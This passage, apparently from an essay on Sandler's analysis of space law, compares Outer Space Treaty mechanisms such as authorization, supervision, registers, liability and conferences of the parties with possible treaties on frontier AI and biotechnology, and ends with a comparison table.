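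Voluntary membership is a more serious weakness. A reckless developer could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits, much as a company with an unpopular mission could decline the Space Commerce Certification. Under an Article VI clause, every developer would need authorization.

### Rules that can change in time

Even a well-staffed regulator needs rules that keep up with the technology. Sandler finds no workable way to make new binding rules for space. A new treaty or amendment would need an implausible degree of agreement among more than 110 countries with different priorities. Customary law develops slowly and remains disputed even on space mining, where several governments have acted on their own view of the law. Voluntary guidelines are easier to adopt, but officials at several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the pros and cons before deciding whether to comply.

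Sandler proposes a conference of the parties, a regular meeting where the treaty's members could agree on what terms such as "continuing supervision" mean without amending the text. The US Senate and other national bodies would then not need to ratify each decision. The Vienna Convention allows interpreters to rely on later agreements of this kind, and in a 2025 opinion the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate treaty's conference may count as such agreements. The UN space committee cannot do the same at present, because even its unanimous resolutions are only recommendations.

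A conference would help most where governments already agree. Spacefaring countries broadly accept the need to limit debris, so they could turn existing guidelines into an agreed reading of "due regard". Governments agree on much less about AI, and a conference would not create that agreement.

Sandler's account still suggests that a treaty on AI or biotechnology should include, from the start, a way to update its rules. The Outer Space Treaty came just before the environmental agreements of the early 1970s that introduced regular conferences for this purpose, and its members have never added them.

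For AI, even an annual conference could be too slow. By the estimates Barnett cites, the computing needed for a dangerous capability could fall to a third or a sixtieth of its previous level between meetings. The treaty could instead lower its computing threshold automatically each year unless members voted to keep it. A technical committee like COSPAR's panel could handle more detailed standards.

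The table applies these comparisons to each part of the space model.

| Part of the space model | Frontier AI | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility for private activities | Transfers | Transfers |
| Authorization in advance | Transfers to large training runs and releases, but should also cover companies as a whole | Needs changing: license DNA suppliers and the steps towards mirror organisms |
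| Continuing supervision | Transfers to developers and closed models; does not transfer to published weights | Transfers to laboratories and suppliers; does not transfer to organisms that have spread |
| A register of objects | Needs changing: register developers, data centres and closed models | Needs changing: keep records of samples, DNA orders and buyers |
| Monitoring by other states from a distance | Needs changing: satellites can find data centres, but inspectors must see inside | Does not transfer |
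| Liability based on who took part in the launch | Needs changing: share liability among those who built, modified or released the model | Needs changing: share liability among those who supplied or made the organism, where records allow |
| Compensation without proof of fault | Transfers to limited damage, with insurance and shared funds; does not transfer to catastrophes | The same |
| A treaty with no body to update it | Does not transfer | Does not transfer |
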